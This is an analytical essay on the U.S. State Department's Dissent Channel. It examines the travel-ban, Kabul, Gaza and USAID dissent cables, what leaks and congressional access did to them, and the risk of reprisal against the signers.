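The first draft came from Washington. According to a New York Times report archived by News Sniffer, its sponsors began work as word of the order leaked and quickly found more than 100 signers. Diplomats then forwarded the draft to friends in Jakarta, across Africa and elsewhere, and one version appeared on Facebook. To sign, people emailed "I'm in" with their name, title and post. Some edited the text before passing it on. The New York Times' *State Dept. Dissent Cable on Trump's Ban Draws 1,000 Signatures* (2017) describes would-be signers who could not work out who was in charge.

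On Monday morning, 30 January, Wittes, Hennessey and Jurecic (2017) published a draft of the cable on the legal site Lawfare, with the names blacked out, before the diplomats had submitted it. The Foreign Service Journal's *State's Dissent Channel Lights Up* (2017) gives that day as the date of submission, but the Times reported that people were still delivering the cable and asking to sign it on Tuesday afternoon. By then it had around 1,000 signatures, or about 4 percent of the department's Foreign Service and Civil Service staff. Toh (2017), in *900 State Department Officials Are Reportedly Protesting Against Trump's Travel Ban*, gives a slightly lower figure and reports that the cable went to Tom Shannon, the acting Secretary of State.

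Peter Van Buren, a former diplomat, wrote in The Washington Diplomat's *State Department Memo on Trump's Refugee Ban Long on Rhetoric* (2017) that someone had merged several versions into the one submitted, so some signers did not see the final text until it leaked. The published draft does look like it was written by many people, since it refers to "these six countries" in some places and "these seven countries" in another.

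### What the signers argued

The signers mainly argued that the ban would not make the country safer. In the draft, reprinted in OpinionGlobal's *Alternatives to Closing Doors in Order to Secure Our Borders* (2017), they wrote that native-born or naturalised citizens had carried out the overwhelming majority of terrorist attacks in the United States. The few attackers who had recently arrived on visas came from a range of countries, including Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, which the order did not cover. The signers also argued that the ban would offend governments whose intelligence the United States needed, and that the children under 15 who made up almost a third of the people it shut out would grow up remembering it.

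The signers also warned of humanitarian and economic harm. The order allowed case-by-case exceptions, but they thought officials could not realistically handle thousands of urgent requests that way. Van Buren disagreed, pointing out that the department already handled similar exceptions throughout immigration law. His objection to their economic argument was stronger. The signers cited almost $250 billion a year in spending by foreign travellers, but that figure covered visitors from the whole world.

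The signers wrote that the ban contradicted "core American and constitutional values" that they had sworn to uphold, and that the immigration system should not contain an actual or implied religious test. They compared the ban to the immigration quotas of the 1920s and the treatment of Japanese Americans in the 1940s. They said little about the law and did not claim that the order was illegal, an omission Van Buren found notable in people who worked with visa law every day.

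Unlike many protests against the ban, the cable included alternatives. The signers proposed placing more Homeland Security staff in visa sections abroad, improving the system embassies use to report possible threats, and continuously checking all visa holders against new information. They advised against focusing on particular nationalities. The Times reported that the alternatives included extra vetting for specific nationalities, so its reporters either misread the text or had a different version.

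Another dissent message, dated 30 January, came from an officer at the consulate in Dubai, which handled visas for Iranians and Iraqis living in the United Arab Emirates. The Intercept's *New State Department Dissent Memo* (2017) quotes the officer describing an office "inundated" by angry and desperate people. One parent feared that a son with cancer would die before the ban ended. The officer had much better evidence of the order's effect on applicants than most of the 1,000 signers, but this message also leaked within a day or so.

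### Spicer's warning and the missing reply

Trump's press secretary, Sean Spicer, responded on the Monday, before the cable had arrived. "They should either get with the program or they can go," he said of the "career bureaucrats" who objected. He added that anyone who had a problem with the President's agenda should consider whether to stay in the job. The department's spokesman, Mark Toner, said the same day that the acting Secretary valued and respected the Dissent Channel.

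Gurman argued in The Nation that Spicer's public threat ended an arrangement dating from Nixon's time, under which presidents tolerated dissent as long as it stayed internal. The threat was more alarming because the White House had removed several senior State Department officials a few days earlier. But the dissent had not stayed internal, as the arrangement required. Spicer was answering questions about a text that anyone could read online.

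On 31 January, 22 members of Congress wrote to Trump asking him to promise that nobody would suffer for using the channel. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Cardin Leads Colleagues in Dissent Cable Letter to Secretary Tillerson*, 11 Democratic senators called Spicer's remark "a veiled threat" and urged Rex Tillerson, the new Secretary of State, to say publicly that he respected the channel. Both letters defended the right to dissent but did not discuss the cable's merits.

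Tillerson took over in early February and inherited the duty to reply. Van Buren predicted in March that the answer would contain nothing of substance, because the department would expect it to leak within minutes. No reply seems to have become public, and it is unclear whether the signers ever received one. The procedure was far too slow for this dispute. Even the shorter of the two normal deadlines, 30 working days, ran until mid-March, and Trump had replaced the order by then.

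The evidence about reprisals is thin. Bethany Milton, the consular officer who was the cable's main author, told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that she never felt anyone had retaliated against her. She knew of one other person who she believed had suffered for the cable and who retired quietly instead of fighting. The Inspector General's office told the two investigators in May 2020 that the most recent formal complaints of reprisal for using the channel dated from 2014 and 2015. However, the office did not specifically track such complaints, and they would not include cases where someone retired quietly instead of filing one.

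The signers also had reason to doubt Brian Hook, who was in charge of the channel as head of the Policy Planning Staff in Trump's first year. The Inspector General later found that he had removed a career employee from her job for political reasons. Hook denied doing anything improper, and the case was unrelated to the cable.

### Did the cable help to change the ban?

The first order lasted a week. A federal judge in Seattle suspended it on 3 February in a case brought by Washington State, and an appeals court refused to restore it. Trump then issued two more versions.

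| Version | Who it kept out | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2017 | Citizens of seven countries for 90 days; all refugees for 120 days; Syrian refugees indefinitely | A judge suspended it on 3 February |
| 6 March 2017 | Citizens of six countries, without Iraq, for 90 days; all refugees for 120 days; current visa holders and permanent residents exempt | A judge in Hawaii blocked it on 15 March |
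| 24 September 2017 | Many citizens of Chad, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Somalia, Syria, Venezuela and Yemen, with no end date | The Supreme Court upheld it in June 2018 |

The courts forced the first revision, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Refugee Assistance Project ("IRAP") v. Trump* attributes to developments in the appeals court that had heard the Seattle case. Iraq came off the list on the advice of Pentagon officials, according to The Washington Diplomat. The third version appeared on the day the second was due to expire, according to the Clearinghouse's summary of *Pars Equality Center v. Trump*.

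Some of the March changes resemble what dissenters had asked for. The new order set out criteria for case-by-case waivers, which the signers had dismissed as unworkable under the old one, and it exempted the permanent residents whose difficulties the officer in Dubai had described. But lawyers were raising many of the same problems in court, and judges, unlike diplomats, could stop the order. There is no evidence that anyone revising the order consulted the cable. All three versions also barred people because of their nationality, which was what the signers most objected to.

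Hawaii attached the cable to its complaint against the March order, as the docket in Justia's *State of Hawaii v. Trump* shows. The joint appendix in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) also lists it among the exhibits to a later complaint. Hawaii's lawyers evidently found the cable useful, but that doesn't mean it persuaded a judge. They also had a better source of expert opinion in a joint declaration, reproduced by Justia, that Madeleine Albright and other former national security officials gave under their own names. Hawaii lost in the Supreme Court by five votes to four.

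The letters to Trump and Tillerson are the only clear result in Congress, and no law followed. The Congressional Research Service listed the cable among those that had not shifted policy, but it also found that the leak had contributed to wider debate and scrutiny of the ban. That contribution is hard to isolate, since crowds were already protesting at airports across the country. The cable added the opinion of people who issued visas for a living. That opinion reached the public and the courts only through the leak, which broke the confidentiality the channel is supposed to provide.

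### Who should sign a dissent?

In April 2017 Jonathan Peccia, the political counselor in Tunis, criticised the signers in *Dissenting from the Current Trend* (2017), published in The Foreign Service Journal. He thought diplomats should distinguish personal from professional disagreement with a policy. In his view, officers who did not have to implement a policy had only a personal objection, and airing it undercut the colleagues who did. Real dissent should belong to "the most proximate implementer". Peccia wrote that the rules protected individual dissent because it took courage. Group dissents leaked to the press reduced dissent to a competition for "likes" and looked like "risk-free self-aggrandizement". He feared that this administration and later ones would stop listening to the department.

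Steven Alan Honley, a former Foreign Service officer, replied in June in The Foreign Service Journal's *Letters* (2017), pointing out that mass protests over Vietnam had led to the channel's creation. He wrote that nearly every judge who had heard challenges to the first order had blocked it, citing arguments like the signers'. The rulings support his claim that the signers had solid grounds, though judges could reach similar conclusions without reading the cable. Honley also objected that Peccia could not know the signers' motives or who had leaked the draft. He added that under Peccia's rule, only consular officers and the desk officers for the affected countries would have any business worrying about the ban.

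Peccia's rule is much stricter than the department's, though it would not have excluded every signer, since some were consular officers. His point about expertise is stronger, because the officer in Dubai could report things that a signer in an unrelated job could not, and the thousandth signature added no new facts. One diplomat told the Times that many colleagues were using the cable to make a broader complaint that the administration was sidelining their department. A Secretary reading the list could not tell how many signers had thought hard about visas.

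The term "risk-free" was unfair, because some officials refused to sign for fear of hurting their careers. Veteran diplomats told the Times that nobody could prove why an officer had missed out on an ambassadorship. The danger to each signer probably fell as the list grew, since it would be difficult to punish 1,000 people, but the early signers could not have known how many others would join.

Timothy Lawson, a retired senior officer, blamed the cable for "blowback" against the whole Foreign Service, including threats to its budget and staffing. He offered no evidence that the cable had caused the threats, and Honley thought the service's critics in the administration had distrusted the service anyway.

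Harry Kopp, another former diplomat, made a more careful case against mass signing in The Foreign Service Journal in September 2017. He argued that a memo with even 50 signers is sure to leak, and that its real audience then becomes the public. Such memos, he wrote, are "valued chiefly for their bulk." He argued that they become political statements, and that career officials who enter a partisan fight will almost surely lose it.

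The same issue contained an example of the quieter approach. Elzar Camper, a diplomatic security specialist, had sent his own dissent cable immediately after the travel ban. He deliberately avoided the ban itself and proposed that his bureau do more to screen visa applicants, which he presented as a better way to achieve the order's aims. In its reply, the department addressed most of his points and agreed that its 2006 strategy might need updating. His bureau's leaders used some of his suggestions in meetings with National Security Council staff. But his main request was for the department to promote the bureau as the government's lead on visa security abroad, and it would not do so. Camper got further than the 1,000 signers, at least partly because he was offering to help with the President's policy while they wanted it abandoned.

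Edmund McWilliams, a retired senior officer, answered Kopp in The Foreign Service Journal's *Dissent in a Time of Crisis* (2017). He considered confidential dissent inadequate when the administration was leaving senior posts empty and proposing deep budget cuts. He wrote that retiring senior officers owed their junior colleagues more than silence and should tell the public why they were leaving. Milton stayed for another two and a half years after writing the cable. When she resigned in the summer of 2019, after 11 years in the service, she explained her reasons in The New York Times. According to Salon's *Trump admin official reveals why she's refusing to work for the president* (2019), she finally decided to leave when she heard Trump's supporters chant "Send her back" about Ilhan Omar, a Somali-born member of Congress.

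## Leaked cables and Congress's demands to read them: Afghanistan and Gaza, 2021–2024

The Syria and travel-ban drafts leaked while the President could still change course. Diplomats in Kabul sent a dissent cable in July 2021, but news of it came out only after the city had fallen, and Congress had to wait another 21 months to see it. A few months later, the war in Gaza prompted more dissent cables, and journalists soon obtained some of them.

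### The warning from Kabul

On 14 April 2021 President Biden announced that all American troops would leave Afghanistan, as the Trump administration had promised the Taliban in February 2020. The embassy in Kabul would stay open. As the Taliban took more territory, some embassy staff came to believe their superiors were not preparing for the worst.

In a 2024 report that recommended holding Secretary of State Antony Blinken in contempt of Congress, the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee quoted interview notes from the State Department's review of the Afghanistan withdrawal. According to the notes, embassy employees met secretly to discuss an evacuation because Ross Wilson, who ran the embassy, discouraged planning for one, and security officials complained that colleagues had softened their warnings. Republicans chose which notes to quote, but if the notes are accurate,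 these employees could not get their views heard through the usual channels.

On 13 July, 23 embassy staff sent a dissent cable. The text is still classified, so the public knows it only through anonymous sources and the members of Congress who later read it. The signers warned that Kabul could collapse soon after the 31 August deadline for troops to leave, according to AllSides' *Confidential State Department Cable in July Warned of Afghanistan’s Collapse* (2021), which summarises the original newspaper report. They also suggested ways to limit the damage. According to NBC Bay Area's *Diplomats Urged State Dept. to Begin Evacuations From Afghanistan Last Month*, they wanted the department to start an airlift and describe Taliban atrocities more bluntly.

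The department replied on 20 July, according to remarks by Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman, that an Afghan women's organisation reposted (RAWA, 2023). That was much faster than the 30 to 60 working days the rules allow. The head of the Policy Planning Staff testified that Blinken had personally read and "cleared" the cable. Dissents don't need approval, so he presumably meant that Blinken had approved the reply.

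An email released under the Freedom of Information Act shows that both Deputy Secretaries and the Under Secretary for Political Affairs received the cable the day it arrived. In the covering note, the Policy Planning Staff asked whether they wanted to give guidance "to shape our response". Monaghan (2025), in *Biden's Failure in Afghanistan*, written for a conservative legal group, takes the question as proof that the department cared mainly about public relations. A more natural reading is that the staff was asking for help with the reply it had to write. The email shows that the staff followed the procedure, but not whether anyone considered changing the plan.

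### What Blinken did about it

Kabul fell on 15 August, and the department asked for a military evacuation the same day. Over the next two weeks, American forces flew out more than 120,000 people. A bomb at an airport gate on 26 August killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans.

Berndt and Holzer quote Blinken telling senators in 2021 that he had factored what he read and heard into "my thinking and into my actions". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Questions Secretary Blinken on Afghanistan Withdrawal* (2024) shows him more defensive at a House hearing in December 2024. Michael McCaul, the committee's Republican chairman, said that one of Blinken's deputies had testified that Blinken took no step in response to the cable. Blinken said this was incorrect but did not name a step in the published exchange. He argued instead that every intelligence assessment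 had projected that the Afghan government would hold Kabul until the end of the year.

Issa claimed that every prediction in the cable had come true. If the leaked description is right, he overstated this, because the signers expected the collapse after the troops had left, and it came two weeks before the withdrawal deadline. So Blinken can say that nobody foresaw how fast Kabul would fall. But the staff's forecast was much closer than those of the intelligence agencies he cited, and an airlift begun in July would have helped whether the collapse came before or after the troops left.

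The committee's Republicans found that the embassy neither cut its staff substantially nor produced a workable evacuation plan after the cable. In a staff memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats (2024) note that in the same month the administration began flying out Afghans who had applied for special visas. They do not credit the cable with this, and planning for the flights had probably started before it arrived. They say the department was reluctant to do more because its leaders feared that a visible departure would undermine a weak government, though senior officers had wanted to close the embassy earlier. The Democrats treat the fact that President Ashraf Ghani fled on the day the evacuation was requested as proof of this. It is poor proof, because the Taliban were already entering the city. But the fear was reasonable in July, when Blinken would have risked hastening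 the collapse the signers were warning about by doing what they asked.

### How members of Congress came to read the cable

The Wall Street Journal reported on the cable on 19 August 2021, four days after Kabul fell. Its sources, a US official and a person familiar with the cable, could have been signers, recipients or neither. They described the cable, but no newspaper published it.

Gregory Meeks, the Democrat who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked for the cable that year, according to Courthouse News. McCaul repeated the request in January 2023, after Republicans had won the House, and served a subpoena on Blinken on 28 March. The Associated Press called the effort unprecedented (*House GOP to subpoena Blinken over Afghanistan dissent cable*, Local 10, 2023), although a House committee had subpoenaed Thomas Boyatt's Cyprus memo in 1975.

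McCaul had offered to read the document privately instead of receiving a copy, and to let the department hide the signers' names. Blinken still refused. The department instead offered a one-page summary and a briefing, which took place on 27 April. McCaul (2023) wrote on 5 May that these did not satisfy the subpoena, and threatened to hold Blinken in contempt of Congress. On 17 May the department partly gave in, and on 23 May McCaul and Meeks read the cable and the reply at the State Department.

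McCaul then demanded the same access for the other 49 members of the committee. The department agreed on 5 June, and McCaul declared the subpoena satisfied. The members could read the cable but not publish it. In the Washington Examiner's *‘Embarrassing’ Afghan dissent cable showed warnings ignored by Biden administration* (2023), the Republican congressman Mike Waltz complained that a document should not be classified merely because it is embarrassing.

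The settlement went further than the one over Boyatt's memo, in which the department gave Congress his argument mixed with other people's. After his visit, McCaul wrote that the summary had not conveyed how urgent the warnings were. He was not a neutral reader, but the department had an obvious reason to make the warnings sound milder in its summary, because it was accused of ignoring them.

The contempt resolution that the committee approved in September 2024 concerned Blinken's refusal to testify on a particular date, not the cable. The accompanying report also proposed permanently requiring the Secretary to share any dissent cable about the safety of embassy staff or American citizens with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the leaders of both parties on the relevant committees, while protecting the authors' identities. Under such a rule, people who could question Blinken would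 have seen the Kabul cable before the evacuation began.

### Should Congress see dissent cables?

In April 2023, Dan Fried, a retired ambassador, agreed that Congress should investigate the withdrawal but thought it could do so without the cable. In *Congress Can Investigate the Afghanistan Withdrawal Without Compromising a Vital Dissent Channel*, published by Just Security, he argued that the department's internal review and testimony from Wilson would show as much or more. He thought that forcing the department to hand over the cable would make future dissenters less candid and drag them into fights between Congress and the administration.

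Eric Rubin, the president of AFSA, agreed. He told the Federal News Network that sharing signed cables with Congress was a "red line" for the union, because people would not feel safe using the channel. Rubin had signed the Bosnia letter of 1993, and he thought that doing so had helped his career even though the letter leaked.

James Jeffrey, who had helped to organise three evacuations of diplomats, answered Fried in Just Security's *The State Department Should Provide Congress the Dissent Channel Cable*. He wanted the department to make an exception and release the cable with the names of its authors and the senior officials removed. He wrote that people who risk their careers to dissent want the department to take their arguments seriously, and that leaders are more likely to do so if Congress may one day ask why they rejected those arguments. He doubted that dissenters fear publicity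 much, since some had circulated drafts so widely for signatures that a leak was almost certain.

Jeffrey's point about circulation applies to the Syria and travel-ban dissents but has little bearing on an officer who writes alone, without a thousand colleagues to hide among. Removing the officer's name may not help if only one person at the post could have written the cable. Fried's alternative also had a weakness, because the committee had to threaten Blinken with contempt a second time, in 2024, before it got the interview notes behind the department's review. Those notes contained much of the evidence that staff had feared a collapse.

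McCaul answered the worry about candour differently, writing that if officials stopped speaking frankly, it would be because Blinken had ignored them in July 2021. Boyatt agreed that giving Congress access would not discourage dissent, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Reads Afghanistan Dissent Channel Cable and State Response*.

Five months after the committee's members read the Kabul cable, diplomats sent at least three dissents about Gaza in little more than a month, compared with a long-run average of about nine a year on all subjects. Congress's success in gaining access to the cable had evidently not deterred everyone from dissenting. This is only rough evidence, because nobody can count the cables that officers decided against writing, and people who feel strongly about a war may accept risks that an officer with doubts about a trade policy would not.

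Fried was right about the gamesmanship. After both men read the cable, McCaul used it against Blinken, and Meeks accused Republicans of twisting the investigation's findings for an election. Still, without the cable McCaul would have had a much weaker reply to the claim that no one saw the collapse coming. The best arrangement would probably give a few members of both parties early, private access to cables about people's safety and withhold most others. Congress has a much stronger case for reading a warning about an embassy than for reading an argument about, say, relations with Chile.

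### The Gaza cables

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people. By mid-November, Israel's assault on Gaza had killed more than 11,000 Palestinians, according to the territory's Hamas-run health ministry. Biden's administration backed Israel while expressing concern for civilians.

Dissent over Gaza became public before the cables were sent. Josh Paul, a veteran State Department official, resigned in October and made his reasons public. HuffPost revealed that diplomats were working on a dissent cable they had not yet sent. Axios' *State Dept. employee accuses Biden of "genocide" amid calls for Gaza ceasefire* (2023) describes an employee who publicly attacked the President while seeking support for another dissent cable.

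Reporters obtained at least two of the texts in November. In the first, the signers wanted the United States to press for a ceasefire and to criticise Israel publicly as well as Hamas. They argued that the gap between American statements and events in Gaza made the country look like "a biased and dishonest actor" (quoted in Atkins, *GAZA POLICY*, 2023). This was an argument about American interests, which a Secretary might be willing to discuss.

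The second was a five-page memo that reached the Policy Planning Staff on 3 November and leaked to Axios about ten days later. According to Truthout's *Scathing Internal State Dept. Dissent Memo Slams US Aid*, 100 employees of the State Department and USAID signed it. They also called for a ceasefire, but they accused Israel of war crimes and Biden of "spreading misinformation". A Secretary of State would probably not endorse that accusation against his own President, even in private. By 13 November diplomats had sent at least three cables, according to AllSides' *State Department employees send Blinken ‘dissent’ cables over Gaza policy* (2023), so at least one drew much less attention than the others.

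Blinken responded with a letter to all staff on 13 November, after returning from a nine-day trip to the region. He acknowledged that the suffering was taking "a profound personal toll" on many of them, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Blinken confronts dissent over Biden's Gaza policy within the State Department* (2023). He also told them "we're listening", according to Dawn's *Facing State Dept dissent over Gaza, Blinken tells staff* (2023). The Washington Post soon obtained that letter too. A department spokesperson said that officials expected and appreciated differences of opinion. Trump's press secretary had told dissenters to leave in 2017, but nobody did so this time.

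The policy changed much less than the tone. Blinken had asked Israel for humanitarian pauses during the same trip, and Israel agreed to limited ones. The 100 signers are very unlikely to have prompted that request, since he set off at about the time they sent their memo. They also wanted a ceasefire, which goes well beyond a pause. By September 2024 Blinken was in Egypt working on ceasefire talks, but there is no evidence that the cables had influenced him, and many governments and voters had been asking for a ceasefire for months.

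A year after resigning, Paul told HuffPost that dissent inside the government had "if anything, increased". By then, four more State Department officials had resigned publicly over the policy. HuffPost also reported that Biden's stubbornness had limited internal pushback. Both accounts could be true if officials disagreed as much as ever but, like George Kenney's colleagues during the Bosnian war, saw no point in putting their objections in writing.

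### What a leak adds

A confidential dissent puts little pressure on a Secretary, since the matter can end with the reply. Once the text is public, the administration has to defend its policy to reporters, foreign governments and Congress against people who work for it. The pressure is greater if the signers are numerous, senior or well placed to know the facts. Senior signers have been rare. Mid-ranking and junior staff circulated one of the Gaza memos, according to The Dissenter's *Israel's Assault on Gaza*, and the Syria signers were also mostly mid-level. The 23 people in Kabul had a different kind of authority because they were describing a danger to themselves.

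More signatures also make a leak more likely. Suppose each signer independently has a 1 percent chance of giving the text to a reporter. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^n for n signers, which is about 21 percent for the 23 people in Kabul, 63 percent for 100 signers and nearly 100 percent for 1,000. The 1 percent is invented, and people other than the signers can also leak, but the calculation shows why a dissent with hundreds of names is likely to leak even if almost everyone involved is discreet.

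The risk of a leak gives leaders a reason to answer a dissent well only if a good answer makes the leak less likely. Once a draft has gone to hundreds of inboxes, or has appeared in the newspapers before the Secretary has read it, a careful reply can no longer prevent the leak. A large dissent is therefore not much of a threat. A small group with a strong case may have more leverage in private than a crowd, as long as its members could plausibly go public later and have not yet done so.

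The Kabul cable is discouraging because even the risk of exposure did not prompt an early evacuation. Blinken and his deputies knew in July 2021 that 23 employees had put a warning in writing, and that the warning would look terrible if Kabul fell. They answered within a week but did not evacuate early. Fear of exposure only influences leaders who think the dissenters may be right, and Blinken and his deputies may have been too confident in the intelligence assessments to expect the warning to embarrass them.

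Publicity can also make things worse for dissenters. Leaders who expect leaks show sensitive papers to fewer people, as officials did with the Blood telegram once it reached Washington. Diplomats who see fewer papers know less about the reasons for a policy, so their next dissent is likely to be weaker. The leaked email in HuffPost's 2024 article showed that the department was worried about leaks to HuffPost.

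Outsiders may also treat the signers as disloyal. The American Center for Law and Justice (ACLJ), the conservative group that published Monaghan's article, was outraged that Biden's officials had ignored the dissenters in Kabul. But ACLJ's *Deep State Undermining Biden on Israel* described the Gaza memo as the work of the "Deep State", and the group filed requests for government records about it. Both sets of diplomats had used the same channel to tell the same President he was wrong. The ACLJ seems to have judged them by whether it agreed with them, and dissenters should expect many politicians to do the same.

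A leak may make a leader less willing to abandon a policy they have defended in public, because a concession would look like surrender and invite more leaks. This is plausible but hard to demonstrate. Biden was firmly committed to supporting Israel before any of the cables leaked, so his later refusal to change course does not show that the leaks had this effect.

### Who discloses a dissent, and why it matters

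A signer who leaks breaks a promise of confidentiality to the other signers, some of whom may have joined only because they expected the text to stay internal. An official who did not sign but wants the policy changed can leak the dissenters' work without sharing their risk. Someone like that may have leaked the Syria memo, which suited officials who had already lost the argument with Obama. In both cases the Secretary is likely to suspect the signers, and an innocent signer has no good way to prove who was responsible. Berndt and Holzer warn that leaks can turn the channel into a political weapon against dissenters as well as senior officials.

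Lawful disclosure, through a subpoena or the Freedom of Information Act, is fairer to the signers than a leak because the department knows who is reading the text and can remove the names first. But it is slow. McCaul read the Kabul cable 22 months after the embassy sent it, too late to help anyone in Kabul, though it could still help to assign blame.

Some of the most damaging leaks are of official assessments rather than dissents. ProPublica obtained an April 2024 USAID memo and a list of the supporting evidence. The memo concluded that Israel was arbitrarily denying and impeding American aid to Gaza. Because this was the agency's formal finding, officials could not dismiss it as the opinion of some unhappy employees. Staff with facts to report may do better to put them in an ordinary assessment, if their superiors will let them, than to save them for a dissent cable.

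### The cables nobody hears about

The public evidence from these cases cannot establish that leaks fail or that the Dissent Channel does, because each way a recent cable becomes known tends to reveal a particular kind of cable.

| How outsiders learn of a dissent | Which dissents they are likely to see |
|---|---|
| A leak | Those with many signers, on policies that are already controversial |
| A subpoena | Those that preceded a disaster, once the President's opponents control a committee |
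| An AFSA award | Those that colleagues admire, many of them sent by other means |
| Declassification | A broad range, but only decades later |

Subpoenas make dissenters look wiser than they are on average, because they draw attention to warnings that proved right. Fried recalls that in 1994 diplomats used the channel to object to a visa for Gerry Adams, the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. Their advice was ignored, and the visit turned out to be an early step towards peace in Northern Ireland, so no committee has threatened a Secretary of State with contempt over that dissent.

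Leaks probably make the channel look weaker than it is. In the leaked cables, diplomats asked presidents to bomb Syria, drop a travel ban or break with Israel over a war, and requests like these would usually fail even if they stayed secret. Suppose diplomats send 100 dissents. Eighty contain modest requests, and a quarter of those succeed. The other 20 call for a president to reverse a major policy, and one of those succeeds, for a total of 21 successes. If half of the ambitious dissents leak but only two of the modest ones do, the public sees 12 cables and, on average, one success. The success rate appears to be 8 percent instead of 21 percent, even though leaking does not change any outcome in this example.

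These numbers are made up, and the real bias could be smaller. Fried writes that some dissents become public because they succeeded, which would create a bias in the opposite direction. The Congressional Research Service said it based its finding that dissents rarely affect policy on the few messages that are public, but people who repeat the finding tend to leave out that qualification.

Some of the Gaza cables leaked and others did not, while the policy and the Secretary stayed the same, so they might offer a better comparison if the unleaked texts were available. Without those texts, outsiders cannot tell whether the requests in them were easier to grant or whether Blinken granted any.

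Berndt and Holzer say that recent dissents have led to new policies and changes to existing ones, but that these messages are still classified. Holzer is in a position to know, but the department could make the claim easier to check by publishing each year how many dissents it received, their broad subjects, and how many led to a change. It could do this without naming anyone or releasing any cables.

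## The USAID cable of 2025 and diplomats' fear of reprisal

In March 2025 more than 700 officials signed a dissent cable asking Secretary of State Marco Rubio to stop dismantling USAID, the main American foreign aid agency. By then, little of the agency was left. President Trump had frozen almost all foreign aid on 20 January, his first day back in office, pending a 90-day review. By early March the administration had decided to end nearly 5,800 of 6,200 multi-year awards, worth $54 billion, according to *US Diplomats in Dissent Cable to Rubio Protest USAID Dismantling* (2025), a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat. Thousands of USAID staff were on leave, and the agency had lost its offices.

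According to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*, the signers wanted Rubio to stop breaking up USAID, restore foreign aid, restart vital programmes, halt the layoffs and respect federal job protections in later staffing decisions. Many signers worked for USAID, but State Department diplomats and civil servants signed too.

The signers made their case largely in the administration's own terms. Rubio had promised a foreign policy that would make America safer, stronger and more prosperous, and they wrote that they had dedicated their lives to the same aims. They called aid "a strategic tool" and warned that rival powers would move in where the United States pulled out. They also argued that the government's unpaid bills were hurting the American economy.

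The signers' easiest claim to check was that lifesaving aid remained frozen even though Rubio had exempted it. Two Democratic senators, Shaheen and Schatz (2025), had similarly written on 27 February that Rubio had ended programmes he had himself exempted. When a reporter raised such cases at a briefing on 6 March, State Department spokesperson Tammy Bruce replied that the department reversed mistakes and that groups could ask for a waiver. At least three of the ten cable authors whom AFSA later honoured were well placed to know, because they had managed USAID contracts and grants in Mexico or Ukraine.

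The demands about layoffs were easier to dismiss, because many signers were defending their own jobs. The channel accepts personnel questions only if they bear on policy, but these plainly did, since USAID could not deliver aid without staff. The signers also accused the agency's critics of a "smear campaign". They named nobody, but the most prominent critic was Elon Musk, whom Trump had put in charge of dismantling the agency, so Rubio could hardly agree with them without criticizing a colleague.

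### A cable the department said it had not received

As with the travel ban, reporters had the text before the department did. The organisers were still collecting signatures on the morning of 5 March. Pamuk (2025) wrote that day in *Hundreds of US diplomats join letter to Rubio* that they were expected to file the cable, and a later version of the Reuters story said they had. On 6 March Bruce told reporters that the department was "very proud" of its dissent procedure but that this message "did not actually go out in that framework" (U.S. State Department, 2025, transcript).

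Andrea Capellán, who co-wrote the cable, later said that the Secretary of State had publicly denied its existence. She may have been thinking of Bruce's narrower denial that anyone had sent the message through the Dissent Channel, which may have been true at the time. Parkhomenko (2026), in *Defending Development*, confirms that the group submitted the cable in March but does not give the day.

Some of the 700 signed without giving their names, so they evidently did not trust the channel's promise of confidentiality.

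### Did the cable achieve anything?

AFSA gave the ten authors its 2025 award for dissent by mid-level officers. In its account of the award, AFSA's Foreign Service Journal credits the cable with increasing scrutiny within the government and says it "prompted congressional inquiries", but does not name any.

Members of Congress had started asking questions well before the cable. On 4 February, a letter to Rubio published by Senator Heinrich's office (2025) condemned the "brazen and illegal attempts to destroy" USAID, and Shaheen and Schatz wrote three weeks later. Some of the later inquiries had other causes. A letter of 24 March, published by the House Oversight Democrats (2025), was about USAID's hurried disposal of classified and personnel records on 11 March, after the cable had leaked. In July, Gregory Meeks asked about the cost of moving USAID's work and staff into the State Department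 (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio*, 2025). The cable may have given legislators more material, but they were already interested. Republicans controlled both chambers, so Democrats could not subpoena the cable as Michael McCaul had done with the one from Kabul.

Eric Burkett, another of the ten, was an attaché at the embassy in Kyiv when the group sent the cable. He told the Journal he was proud to have stood up for his colleagues, "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". His assessment fits the events better than AFSA's. On 28 March the department told USAID staff about the agency's transition into the State Department, with the first layoffs due on 2 July. *Death, reform, and power* (Saldinger, 2025) reports that Rubio told senators on 20 May he was "very proud" of the changes. If the group filed the cable in early March, the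 longer of the two normal deadlines for a reply had not passed by then. No reply seems to have become public.

The courts accomplished more than the dissenters, at least for a time, because judges could enforce contracts. On 5 March the Supreme Court left in place an order to pay contractors about $2 billion for work they had already done.

There is no public evidence that anyone was punished for writing the cable, but punishment would have been hard to detect because the layoffs at USAID hit both people who had signed and people who had not. Burkett, at least, still had a career in early 2026, when the Journal listed his next post as Porto Alegre, Brazil.

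### How dissent became riskier

A few weeks before the cable, Trump signed an executive order called "One Voice for America's Foreign Relations". According to The Fulcrum's *Trump Administration Stifles U.S. Embassies Abroad*, the order makes failure to "faithfully implement the President's policy" grounds for discipline, including dismissal. The order also authorised the Secretary of State to revise the Foreign Affairs Manual, which contains the protections for dissenters.

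Read literally, the order does not threaten a diplomat who files a dissent but keeps carrying out the policy, as the Dissent Channel has always required. But superiors decide who is being faithful, and since 2025 they have also had to judge fidelity when considering promotions. Fedweek's *‘Fidelity’ to Current Policies Now Part of Foreign Service Evaluations* describes a new criterion that covers "zealously executing" government policy and aligning oneself and one's team "quickly and completely" with current goals. The criterion replaced one on diversity and inclusion and applies to evaluations through the 2027–2028 cycle. A senior official quoted in Fox News' *Rubio-run State Department dumps Biden-era DEI hiring criteria, replaces with 'fidelity'* called it a "commonsense change" and found it "unbelievable" that the department had not assessed fidelity before.

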